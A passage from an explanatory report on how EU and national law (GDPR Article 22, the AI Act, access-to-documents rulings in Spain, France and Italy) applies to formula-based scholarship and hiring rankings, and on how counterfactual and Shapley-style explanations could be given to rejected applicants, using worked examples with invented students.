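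A lottery doesn't correct biased scores either, since a student whom a biased interviewer marked down may never reach the draw. The draw needs its own audit record, with the entry rule, the entrants' names and odds, and the method of drawing. The committee should fix the entry rule before it sees the applications. Otherwise it could call A and C equal because it likes A, and give A an even chance of money that the formula had awarded to C.

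## Which legal rules apply to a ranking made by formula?

European Union law has no special rules for multi-criteria rankings, but three sets of general rules may apply to them. Data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, the AI Act regulates certain uses of artificial intelligence, and national laws on public documents may let outsiders see how a public body decides. Each has its own test for when it applies, so a plain spreadsheet can produce an automated decision under data protection law without being an AI system under the AI Act.

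Most of the rankings described so far come from Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia, where EU law wouldn't normally apply. They still show how EU law would apply if a European university or charity used the same formulas.

### Is it an automated decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A weighted sum in a spreadsheet is automated processing, even though it involves no artificial intelligence. If the students above the cut-off get the money without anyone reviewing the result, the decision is based solely on that processing.

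The effect on applicants will often be significant enough. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave university admissions and the denial of a job opportunity as examples. A scholarship that determines whether a student can afford to stay at university should count too, though a small book prize probably wouldn't.

An institution may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it and protects applicants' interests, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene. The authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automatic shortlisting. The Turkish faculty that ranked 448 applicants for part-time jobs would find it harder to argue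 that automation was necessary, since its staff could have read every file. Consent is a weak basis for deciding scholarships automatically, because a student who needs the money can hardly refuse.

The rules are stricter for health data, which includes information about disability. The housing formula that Rasoanaivo and Zaraté tested gave disabled students priority. A university that made decisions automatically with this formula would need the students' explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even though the data is used to help them.

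An institution might argue that its formula only produces a score and that somebody else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

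The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose protection, because the agency could claim it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

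The same reasoning could apply to a university that buys its ranking from a software company and almost always follows it. The company would then be making an automated decision and would have its own duties under Article 22. The ruling concerned a probability of repayment and a contract, so it may not extend to scholarships, but if it didn't, applicants would face the same gap in protection.

The rules that apply may differ between stages of the same institution's selection process. The Turkish faculty's final choice would be hard to call solely automated because it included interviews, but the ranking had already excluded 398 applicants before that stage. In the EU, their rejection would be easier to challenge under Article 22 than the final choice, unless somebody had reviewed their files before rejecting them.

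A person who scores an interview has already assessed the applicant. If such ratings carry real weight in the formula, the institution has a good argument that the decision isn't solely automated. The argument is weaker when the ratings barely affect the ranking. If the interview had a weight of 0, as in the extent analysis example, an institution that cited it as human involvement would be citing a score that had no effect on the ranking.

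A person's approval of the finished list counts as human involvement only if it is meaningful. The data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Signing a printed ranking wouldn't be enough. Whether reviewers with real authority often use it is an empirical question rather than a legal one.

If Article 22 applies, a rejected student has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court of Justice interpreted in its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the article, which would let an institution rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

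Britain has already loosened its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions as long as the people affected can learn about them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A scholarship office in Britain therefore mainly needs to have these safeguards in place, while under the current GDPR its decisions must first fit one of the exceptions.

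Turkey's 2016 data protection law does cover the charity's applicants. It lets people object to an unfavourable result that comes from analysing their data exclusively by automated means. The charity might defeat such an objection from a student it interviewed by arguing that the result was not exclusively automated, but this argument would be weaker against a student whom the ranking had excluded before the interviews.

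### Is it an AI system?

The AI Act, an EU regulation that came into force in August 2024, applies more narrowly. It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, even if the system doesn't keep learning after it goes into use.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules defined by people, as well as basic data processing, such as filtering a database or using standard spreadsheet software without AI features. They include expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. The distinction is unclear because people also write all the rules of many expert systems.

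A spreadsheet that computes a weighted sum, using weights and scales the committee chose itself, is almost certainly outside the definition. TOPSIS has more steps, but people fixed all of them in advance, so it seems to fall outside too. Recommending whom to fund doesn't bring either method within the definition, because the European Commission accepts that ordinary software can also produce recommendations.

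Calculating entropy weights is probably still basic data processing, though the case is slightly harder because the weights come from the applicants' data and the Commission describes inference partly as deriving models from data. The formula doesn't learn to perform a task, and a person could do the same arithmetic with a calculator. The classification would change if the committee used an AI assistant in its spreadsheet program to rate the application essays.

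**A fuzzy expert system.** The word "fuzzy" doesn't settle the question. Fuzzy TOPSIS multiplies, adds and measures distances, so it resembles the spreadsheet more than an expert system. A fuzzy expert system works from rules such as "if grades are high and need is high, the score is 1". Suppose a committee writes these four:

| Grades | Need | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 |
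| High | Low | 0.6 |
| Low | High | 0.4 |
| Low | Low | 0 |

With the fixed scales used earlier for students A, B and C, B's normalised scores are 0.925 for grades and 0.6 for need. Say the system treats B's grades as high to degree 0.925 and low to degree 0.075, and B's need as high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4. It multiplies the two degrees to see how far each rule applies, which is a common alternative to taking the smaller one. The rules then apply to degrees 0.555, 0.370, 0.045 and 0.030, and B's score is:

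0.555 × 1 + 0.370 × 0.6 + 0.045 × 0.4 + 0.030 × 0 = 0.795

This equals B's score under the weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because these four rules reduce algebraically to that sum. Every applicant therefore gets the same score from both systems, including C (0.770) and A (0.745).

Yet the law may treat the four rules and the spreadsheet differently. The European Commission lists expert systems and inference engines as AI techniques but excludes fixed rules that work without "logic-based inference". The four rules are therefore probably an AI system and the spreadsheet probably isn't, even though no student could tell which one the committee had used.

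The Commission's examples do little to clarify which systems count as AI. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. It also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says its guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A university with a small rule-based system would be wise to record why it thinks the system is or isn't AI.

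Hoque and colleagues use a language model to produce the grades that TOPSIS turns into a ranking. The model learned from labelled profiles, which is one of the Commission's standard cases of AI. The TOPSIS formula alone might not qualify as AI, but it can't produce its list without the model's grades.

New York City applies a different test to hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires an annual bias audit of certain automated tools, with a published summary. The city's rules cover a tool only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and how important each one is, in order to make the tool's predictions or classifications more accurate. A formula whose weights came entirely from a committee would fall outside the rules, whether it was a spreadsheet or a set of four fuzzy rules.

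The law applies only if the employer also relies heavily enough on the tool. One way to meet this test is to give the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. An employer could therefore avoid the law by giving a model's score a weight of 0.3 and the interview 0.4, unless the score could overrule the other evidence. The weights could be a poor measure of how much the employer relies on the model, because the scale of the scores also affects the ranking.

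### Would the AI Act treat it as high-risk?

The AI Act imposes few requirements on most AI systems and heavier ones on high-risk systems, including those for certain uses in education and employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk and exempt systems, two of which resemble the rankings discussed here.

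The Commission classifies an automated system as high-risk if it assesses eligibility for a scholarship from an applicant's income, expenses and family size, because financial help determines access to education. It treats an "AI-enabled grade calculator" as exempt. The calculator averages a student's marks using the weight of each assessment and gives the result to a teacher, which the Commission considers only a narrow procedural task.

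The two systems could use the same arithmetic, since a weighted average of marks and a weighted sum of scholarship criteria both involve multiplying and adding, but they use it for different purposes. The calculator combines marks a teacher has already given. The scholarship system evaluates a person's economic situation, which counts as profiling, and the AI Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people.

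This explains the scholarship example well enough, but the calculator is an odd example. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission says that scoring or ranking data is unlikely to be a narrow procedural task. A simple weighted average also looks like basic data processing, which wouldn't be AI at all. The calculator example therefore gives a scholarship committee little support, but a committee whose formula is an ordinary spreadsheet probably doesn't need the exemption. The European Commission repeats in the draft's introduction that not every automated decision-making system comes under the Act.

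The scholarship example also leaves some gaps. It concerns eligibility, while most systems in this field rank people who are already eligible, but this is unlikely to matter because a ranking with a cut-off also decides who gets the money. The more important gap is that the high-risk category covers *access* to education. The Turkish charity supports students who have already enrolled, and some of them would stay at university without its help. The Commission's reasoning fits a student who can't enrol without a scholarship better than one who would use it to work fewer hours.

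The Act covers rankings for jobs and internships more directly, because it lists AI systems for recruitment and for evaluating candidates. Student housing is less clear. A public university might come under the rules on essential public assistance, which can include housing assistance, but a room in a residence isn't obviously an essential benefit for every student.

A committee can't avoid the high-risk category by making the final decision itself. The European Commission states in the draft that human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk, although it may help to show that a system does only preparatory work. By contrast, a decision can fall outside Article 22 altogether if a reviewer has real authority over it.

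Splitting the software into parts also does little to avoid the high-risk classification, because the draft treats AI components that jointly influence an individual decision as one system. In Hoque and colleagues' method, the language model's grades determine the order of the candidates. A company that copied the method would almost certainly have a high-risk system, even if it described the model as only reading profiles.

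A model that only copies grades and incomes from documents into a table is harder to classify. The draft exempts tools that extract and organise application data, unless they feed into outputs that materially influence the decision. If a tool copies figures into a ranking, one misread digit in an income could change who receives an award, even though the tool never evaluates anybody.

| System | Automated decision under Article 22? | AI system? | High-risk if it awards scholarships? |
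|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or TOPSIS in a spreadsheet | Yes, without meaningful human involvement | Probably not | No, if it isn't AI |
| Fuzzy expert system | Yes, without meaningful human involvement | Probably | Probably, on the draft's reading |
| Language model feeding TOPSIS | Yes, without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Almost certainly, on the draft's reading |

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, but none seems to have appeared yet. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still describes the draft as awaiting formal adoption after a consultation that was due to close on 23 July. The draft's examples could therefore change, and even the final guidelines won't be binding.

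The high-risk duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an October 2026 update. Systems already in use before a cut-off date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

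From December 2027, the developer of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and some private ones will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to a supervisory authority. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) invites comments on a questionnaire for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

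Under the draft, a developer that claims an exemption must still document why the system qualifies and why it doesn't profile anyone, and must register it in an EU database. A committee using a spreadsheet that falls outside the definition of an AI system has no such duty, even if its badly chosen scale harms poor applicants more than a well-tested AI system would.

### Must a public body publish the formula or the code?

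Where the general public has a right to see a formula, it usually comes from national law on administrative documents, which applies mainly to public bodies. Neither Article 22 nor the high-risk rules give the public this right. Courts in Spain, France and Italy have ruled rather differently on public access to formulas used by public bodies. A private charity or company could normally keep its spreadsheet private, except for what it must disclose to applicants.

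BOSCO is a Spanish government program that electricity companies use when people apply for a discount on their bills. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* describes it as a tool that gives the companies information about vulnerable consumers. It checks whether applicants meet the conditions and does not rank them for a fixed number of discounts. Civio, a Spanish transparency campaign group, asked for the source code after concluding that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified.

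The government refused to release the code, and the lower courts agreed, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and recognised a right of access to the code. It held that when a program applies legal rules to people's entitlements, the public has a strong interest in checking how it does so. Neither intellectual property nor a general claim that disclosure would weaken the program's security automatically outweighed that interest.

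Code would be especially useful for a ranking because it would show the scaling and tie rules that an announcement of the method and weights can leave out. An outsider could also run invented applicants through the program to look for strange results. But if the scale depends on the applicant pool, checking a real applicant's score would still require the other applicants' data.

The ruling hasn't ended disputes in Spain. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government of Galicia won't release the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. The government and the regional transparency commission are both opposing Civio's appeal to the region's high court. They argue that publication would cost the region its return on investment and cite unspecified security problems. Civio replies that the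 Supreme Court already rejected the security argument in BOSCO. The investment argument seems weak for a publicly funded program, but even a full copy of a trained model may not show a jobseeker why it selected one vacancy over another.

**France.** On Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, each course first ranks its own applicants, often with the help of a spreadsheet that scores grades and other criteria. A central algorithm, whose code the government published in 2018, then matches students to places. The local ranking is much closer to a scholarship formula than the central algorithm is, and the law treats it as part of a committee's confidential deliberations.

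French law generally lets someone affected by an individual decision made with an algorithm ask for the parameters that the public body used and, where relevant, their weights. For Parcoursup, parliament replaced this with a more limited right, which lets rejected candidates ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. The student union UNEF requested a university's local algorithm, but France's highest administrative court ruled in 2019 that outsiders had no right to it.

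UNEF then challenged the law itself. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, but upheld the special rule on condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publishes the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. The Council noted that the law doesn't allow institutions to decide on applications by algorithm alone, so a teaching committee has to examine them.

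This compromise protects frank discussion among teachers, which is a fair concern if they debate individual students. But publishing a weight of 0.6 for grades would reveal nothing about any student, so it's hard to see why the weight needs the same protection. A report that lists "grades" and "motivation" and mentions a spreadsheet could meet the Council's condition without disclosing the weights or scales used to decide who got in. The report also appears after the admissions round, so it can help the following year's applicants more than those the committee has just rejected.

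The Italian cases come closest to the problem of an applicant who can't see why someone lower on the list did better. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to schools based on their rank and preferences. The ministry sent some teachers to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted.

A teachers' union asked for the program's source code, and in 2017 the administrative court for the Lazio region ordered the ministry to release it. The court treated the program as an administrative document because the ministry had used it to reach its decisions. In 2018 the same court objected to letting a machine make such decisions at all.

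In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more willing to accept algorithms. It held that a ministry may use one, especially for large numbers of standardised decisions. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule made by people, so the ordinary duties of openness and reasonableness applied. People had to be able to learn who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it assigned and which data it used. The ministry lost because nobody could understand why it had passed over the higher-ranked teachers.

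In December 2019 the same court added that an algorithm shouldn't be the only basis for a decision, that it mustn't discriminate, and that a software supplier's wish for secrecy couldn't override the right to know how the algorithm worked. Italy's 2023 public procurement code applies similar principles when public buyers use algorithms to evaluate bids.

In its 2019 judgment, the Council of State also wanted the technical formula to come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can follow it. Source code alone can't provide this. For students A, B and C, the spreadsheet would show weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The explanation would state that one grade point makes up for 3.75 thousand of monthly family income, and a judge could then ask the university what authority it had to set that rate.

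## What explanation can a rejected applicant be given?

The main European ruling on how to explain an automated decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating company, found her finances too weak. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

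An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to act, on the ground that the company had already met its duty. The customer then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
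- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

Student A, who lost the second of two scholarships to C, would be told their grade average (3.9), their monthly family income (6,000), the normalised scores for each (0.975 and 0.4) and their weighted sum. The explanation would not include intervals, because every difference in income counts. Intervals would matter in Irvanizam's study, which sorted incomes into bands.

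The expert also wanted the customer to be able to check the company's answer against other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. This meant at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation, according to the opinion of the Court's adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real result differed from the one the company sent her, the company had to explain the difference. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit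 assessment* (2025), points out that the Vienna court still had to decide the dispute.

The Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum, but that doesn't justify a scholarship committee hiding its formula. The Court objected to giving a complex formula in place of an explanation, whereas a weighted sum of two criteria fits on one line. Applicants have a separate right to see the data an institution holds about them and check that it is correct.

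### Trade secrets and other people's files

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its formula was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

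The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which matters more for a ranking. A can't check the comparison with C without knowing C's grades and family income, and C has a good reason to keep the income private. An authority could look at both files and confirm the order, but as the Vienna court observed, A would then have to trust the authority instead of checking the result.

In India, an applicant rejected by a public body can also use the Right to Information Act, which covers decision-making processes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the information commission and the high courts have ordered disclosure of computerised criteria, subject to an exemption for commercial confidence.

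### A model explanation

Suppose the committee used the fixed scales from earlier, on which A lost to C by 0.745 to 0.770. It could write to A:

> You came third of three applicants for two scholarships. We scored you on your grade average, recorded as 3.9, and your monthly family income, recorded as 6,000. We measured grades on a scale from 0 to 4 and gave them a weight of 0.6. We measured income on a scale from 10,000 (no points) to zero (full points) and gave it a weight of 0.4. You scored 0.745, with 0.585 from grades and 0.160 from income. The second scholarship went to an applicant who scored 0.770. With the same grades, you would have received it if your family's income had been below 5,375. With the same income, even a 4.0 would have given you only 0.760. These figures apply to this year's applicants and may be different next year. If either figure we recorded is wrong, you can send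 us evidence within 30 days. The committee's chair will then recalculate your score and can change the decision.

A can check the threshold with a calculator. Grades contributed 0.585, so income had to contribute more than 0.185 for the total to exceed 0.770. Income contributes 0.4 × (1 − income/10,000), which is more than 0.185 when income is below 5,375.

Even this letter may reveal C's family income. If A knows that C's grade average is 3.0, A can subtract C's 0.450 for grades from 0.770 and work out that C's family earns 2,000 a month. In a pool of 300, A probably wouldn't know whose score was at the cut-off. With three applicants, the committee might have to leave out the 0.770, but A could still work it out from the income threshold.

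### What the letter leaves out

The statement about 5,375 is a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change in A's data that would have changed the outcome. Several other changes would also have done so.

| Change, with everything else the same | Would A have won? |
|---|---|
| Grade average of 4.0 | No |
| Family income below 5,375 | Yes |
| Grade average of 4.0 and family income below 5,750 | Yes |
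| Weight for grades above 0.64 | Yes |
| Grade scale starting at 2.0 instead of 0 | Yes |
| No application from C | Yes |

Only the first three rows concern A's data. The next two concern the committee's choices, and if the committee explained the decision only in terms of A's income, it would be treating those choices as facts. A might reasonably accept the arithmetic and still ask why grades have a weight of 0.6.

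The ruling may not give A an answer. The institution must describe the procedure and principles it applied, but it could state the weights without the reasons for them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues, using credit scoring as its example, that the law should prioritize justification over explanation. For the scholarship, the committee could add a sentence justifying the trade-off rate: "We treated one grade point as making up for 3,750 in monthly family income because…" If nobody on the committee can finish that sentence, the problem is with the formula.

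The other gap is more technical. Under fixed scaling, the letter's threshold would be the same whether or not D, the weak late applicant, had applied. Under min-max scaling, it moves:

| Fourth applicant, with a family income of 6,000 | Income A needed under min-max | Income A needed under fixed scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | A wins with 6,000 | Below 5,375 |
| Grade average of 2.0 | Below 4,842 | Below 5,375 |
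| Grade average of 1.0 | Below 4,414 | Below 5,375 |

In the last case, A is competing with a different person, because the lower grade stretches the scale so far that C comes first and A has to beat B for the second award. Oddly, with D in the pool, raising A's own average to 4.0 lowers C's score from 0.716 to 0.700 but leaves A's at 0.600, because the highest grade always gets full marks. A committee using min-max could give A a true counterfactual, but A would learn little from it about what the committee values.

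People also tend to read these statements as advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old loan applicant whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She increases her income and saves for two years, assuming the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, but with a complicated model it might not. The paper proposes that lenders add a card stating when the advice stops working. In its example, an applicant must save at least 100 Deutsche Marks and not open a checking account, and changes in other features, such as their job, may alter the decision.

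A weighted sum with fixed scales makes the effect of a change in income much more predictable. Any income below 5,375 would have won A a scholarship, and that threshold falls by 375 for every 0.1 that A's grade average drops. But next year's applicants could be stronger, so the committee can't promise A a scholarship at any particular income.

### Improving, correcting and contesting

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate two ways a counterfactual can help people. It can provide "recourse", which helps someone get a better decision in future, or "contestability", which gives them grounds to demand that an institution revoke a past decision. Huang and Grote treat whether the institution should use the system at all as a separate question of justification.

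The income threshold can help A contest the decision, but it is useless as recourse because nobody should advise a student's parents to earn less. If A's family really earns 5,200 a month, A can see from the threshold that the mistake lost them the scholarship. Huang and Grote would count evidence as sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. A payslip for 5,200 should meet that standard, and A shouldn't have to prove the whole ranking wrong first.

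However, counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find errors. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a woman a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the error if the bank told her that a lower ratio would have been enough, since her real ratio is already lower. If the bank chose to tell her about some other feature instead, she might never find out. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records. A scholarship office could do this before it runs the formula, which would be cheaper than handling appeals, but it wouldn't help A find a mistake in C's file.

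An institution can also choose the counterfactual that suits it, which philosophers call "explanation hacking". Suppose an employer rejects a man who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The employer has an obvious reason to mention only the experience. Checking one feature at a time may not uncover discrimination, because an applicant might have been hired only if she were both white and a man. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of suspect features.

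The Malaysian internship study scored candidates on gender and age. A rejected candidate there should ask whether a different rating on either criterion would have changed the winner, even if the company would rather discuss experience.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the system. For a weighted sum with fixed scales, a committee could put a small calculator online, with no need to limit its use. Under min-max scaling, the calculator's results would depend on other applicants' data, and a few well-chosen queries could reveal the highest and lowest family incomes in the pool.

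All this takes staff time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) accepts that responding to everything people submit could be burdensome, but warns that the right to contest may be meaningless if people lack the information they need to use it.

### Breaking down a score or a rank

Instead of a counterfactual, the committee could show how much each criterion contributed.

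| | Grades | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 | 0.160 | 0.745 |
| C | 0.450 | 0.320 | 0.770 |
| A minus C | +0.135 | −0.160 | −0.025 |

A's row is an accurate breakdown of contributions, but it could easily mislead, because grades look like the main reason for the rejection when they are the main reason A came close. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Edwards and Veale's point that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if people can't use it to contest, correct or object.

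A is most likely to ask for the pairwise comparison in the last row. A's better grades were worth 0.135, but C's lower family income was worth 0.160. Unfortunately, A can also use this comparison to work out C's grades and family income. For example, subtracting 0.135 from 0.585 gives 0.450, which means C's grade average is 3.0. If there were 23 winners, the committee could compare A with their average instead.

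We can subtract one applicant's contributions from another's here because each applicant has a single score. According to *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), this subtraction is correct only when the options can be put in a consistent order. If a method ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, no set of scores can explain all three preferences.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The calculation adds the members one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order. To explain a score, the criteria take the place of the members, and the starting point is often the average applicant. The three students' average score is 0.770. A's grades add 0.055 and A's income subtracts 0.080, which gives 0.745. For a weighted sum, each criterion's Shapley value is its weight multiplied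 by the applicant's difference from the average on that criterion.

But a breakdown of A's score doesn't fully explain why A lost a place. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) applies Shapley values to an applicant's rank, or to whether the applicant is among the winners. In its example of eight college applicants, grades and a test each have a weight of 0.4 and an essay has 0.2. Ranking on the essay alone produces the same top four in the same order as the weighted score, so the criterion with the lowest weight matters most.

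This is because the grade and the test score add up to nine for six of the eight applicants in their table. Those two criteria therefore give all six the same number of points, and only the essay can separate them. The fourth place is less convincing because it depends on how the researchers broke a tie under both formulas. Still, an applicant who saw only the weights would probably have spent too little time on the essay.

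In a simplified version of the calculation for A, an applicant needs at least 0.770 to win. C's file wins, and it still wins with A's grades, at 0.905. With C's grades and A's income, it scores 0.610 and loses. Whether grades or income is changed first, changing the grades never affects who wins and changing the income always does. The whole loss is therefore due to income, although A's better grades added 0.135 to the score.

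Real rankings show the same difference between scores and ranks. Pliatsika and colleagues studied Texas A&M University, ranked 34th in a list of computer science departments. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, but systems research contributed most to its rank. A department that wants to climb the list should look at the second result. A rejected student could use the same kind of information to plan another application, as long as the next applicant pool was similar.

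### Explaining a fuzzy ranking

Fuzzy methods make a decision harder to explain because people must explain a word, a range and a distance. In the earlier example with two interview items, fuzzy TOPSIS put P just behind Q, who won the scholarship.

This version of fuzzy TOPSIS adds up the distances for each criterion, so the committee can show how much each criterion contributes to an applicant's total. With full marks as the ideal, P's distance is 0.351, of which 0.093 comes from the first item and 0.258 from the second. Few applicants would know what to do with those numbers. The committee could explain the result more clearly by telling P: "The interviewers rated your second item 'Medium'. If they had rated it 'High', you would have won." P could then ask what the interviewers heard that led them to that rating.

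This too leaves out that P would have won with the same ratings if the committee had ranked by typical values. A good explanation of a fuzzy result should therefore include the table of words and the rule that reduced the ranges to a single number. It should also mention if another common rule would have changed the winner.

Recent research on explaining these methods mostly serves the people making the decision. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* describes a map that plots each option by its weighted average and the spread of its scores. The map has two dimensions however many criteria there are, so a committee can see how applicants' positions change under different experts' weights. A rejected applicant could learn from it whether a low average or uneven scores led to the rejection, but not which criterion to question.

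In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based Intuitionistic Fuzzy Network TOPSIS Preference Relation Models*, Wan Mustafa (2025) ranked 27 sukuk (Islamic investment certificates) and displayed the results as bar charts. Decision makers confirmed that the charts helped them see the most and least preferred options. That is a reasonable test for investors, but it does not show whether such charts would help rejected applicants understand why they were ranked where they were.

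Other researchers train a second model to imitate a fuzzy ranking and then calculate Shapley values for the imitation. This seems unnecessary for a scholarship, since the committee already has the exact formula. The imitation could also be wrong about applicants near the cut-off.

### Do explanations help?

Early experiments found that more information doesn't always make people feel better treated. Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course, where an algorithm adjusted the grades they gave each other's essays. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they also received a short explanation of the procedure. When Kizilcec added the raw grades and details of the adjustment, the explanation no longer prevented the loss of trust.

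Binns and colleagues (2018) compared several styles of explanation, including contributions and counterfactuals, for decisions such as loans. The style mattered mainly when people saw more than one, and no style was clearly best. Lee and colleagues (2019) tested an algorithm that divided goods among a group. Describing its fairness rules didn't by itself make it seem fairer, and explaining the outcome had mixed effects. Letting the group change the allocation reliably increased perceived fairness.

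A newer study on ranking is more directly relevant but very small. Pliatsika and colleagues gave 13 researchers and research staff 22 questions each about the computer science ranking. The seven who saw explanations of ranks answered 73% correctly, and the six who saw explanations of scores answered 67% correctly, a difference of about one question per person. Those who saw explanations of scores also expressed more distrust of the ranking and the data. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and none of the participants had lost anything because of the ranking. All of them saw explanations, so the study can't show how much either kind helped.

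*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews evidence that explanations make people feel better informed, and that people who feel better informed tend to see a decision as fairer. It also reports that explanations narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, but that too much information can overwhelm people. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works, and that how hard they think about fairness depends partly on their motivation and the decision's relevance to them. If this hypothesis is right, volunteers imagining a rejection may be a poor guide to how A would read the letter.

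Perceived fairness is also a risky goal. A friendly letter could make A feel better about a decision based on the wrong income, and so less likely to appeal. Successful challenges would be a better measure, but none of these experiments counted them. Researchers could plant errors in some invented applicants' files, give participants different kinds of explanation, and count how many found the error and how many challenged a correct decision. I suspect a plain copy of the recorded data would expose more errors in an applicant's own file than any sophisticated method, though it would not expose a bad weight.

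### Would disclosure help applicants game the formula?

Committees may worry that applicants will exploit a formula once they understand it. Huang and Grote take this worry seriously and add that privileged people can usually adapt more easily, so disclosure could increase inequality. For example, a self-employed parent might be able to move income out of the month the committee looks at, while an employee on a fixed salary can't.

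How much this matters depends on the criterion. The committee should be pleased if students respond to the weight for grades by studying harder. Switching to easier courses would be a problem, but students could guess that grades matter without seeing the 0.6 weight. They also know that a need-based scholarship favours low incomes, so keeping the 0.4 weight for income secret wouldn't stop anyone from lying about it. Checking a full year's tax records would make it harder to lie about income or move it between months.

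Secrecy is also unfair, because some applicants will learn the rules anyway, from former winners or a well-connected school. Publishing the weights gives everyone else the same information. The exact cut-off is less useful to a cheat, since nobody knows it until the round is over and it may change the next year.

Disclosing a criterion is riskier when it measures how applicants present themselves. An engineer who read Hoque and colleagues' scoring guide could write a more persuasive LinkedIn summary in an afternoon without becoming better at the job. But people who can pay for career advice probably write that way already, so the company would do better to replace the criterion with a work test than to hide it.

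Hiding the formula would also make it harder for C to see the advantage of recruiting D, but a fixed scale removes that advantage. A committee can reasonably keep some details secret, such as next year's interview questions and which files it will select for extra checks. A doesn't need either to understand or challenge the result.

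## Which people answer for the ranking?

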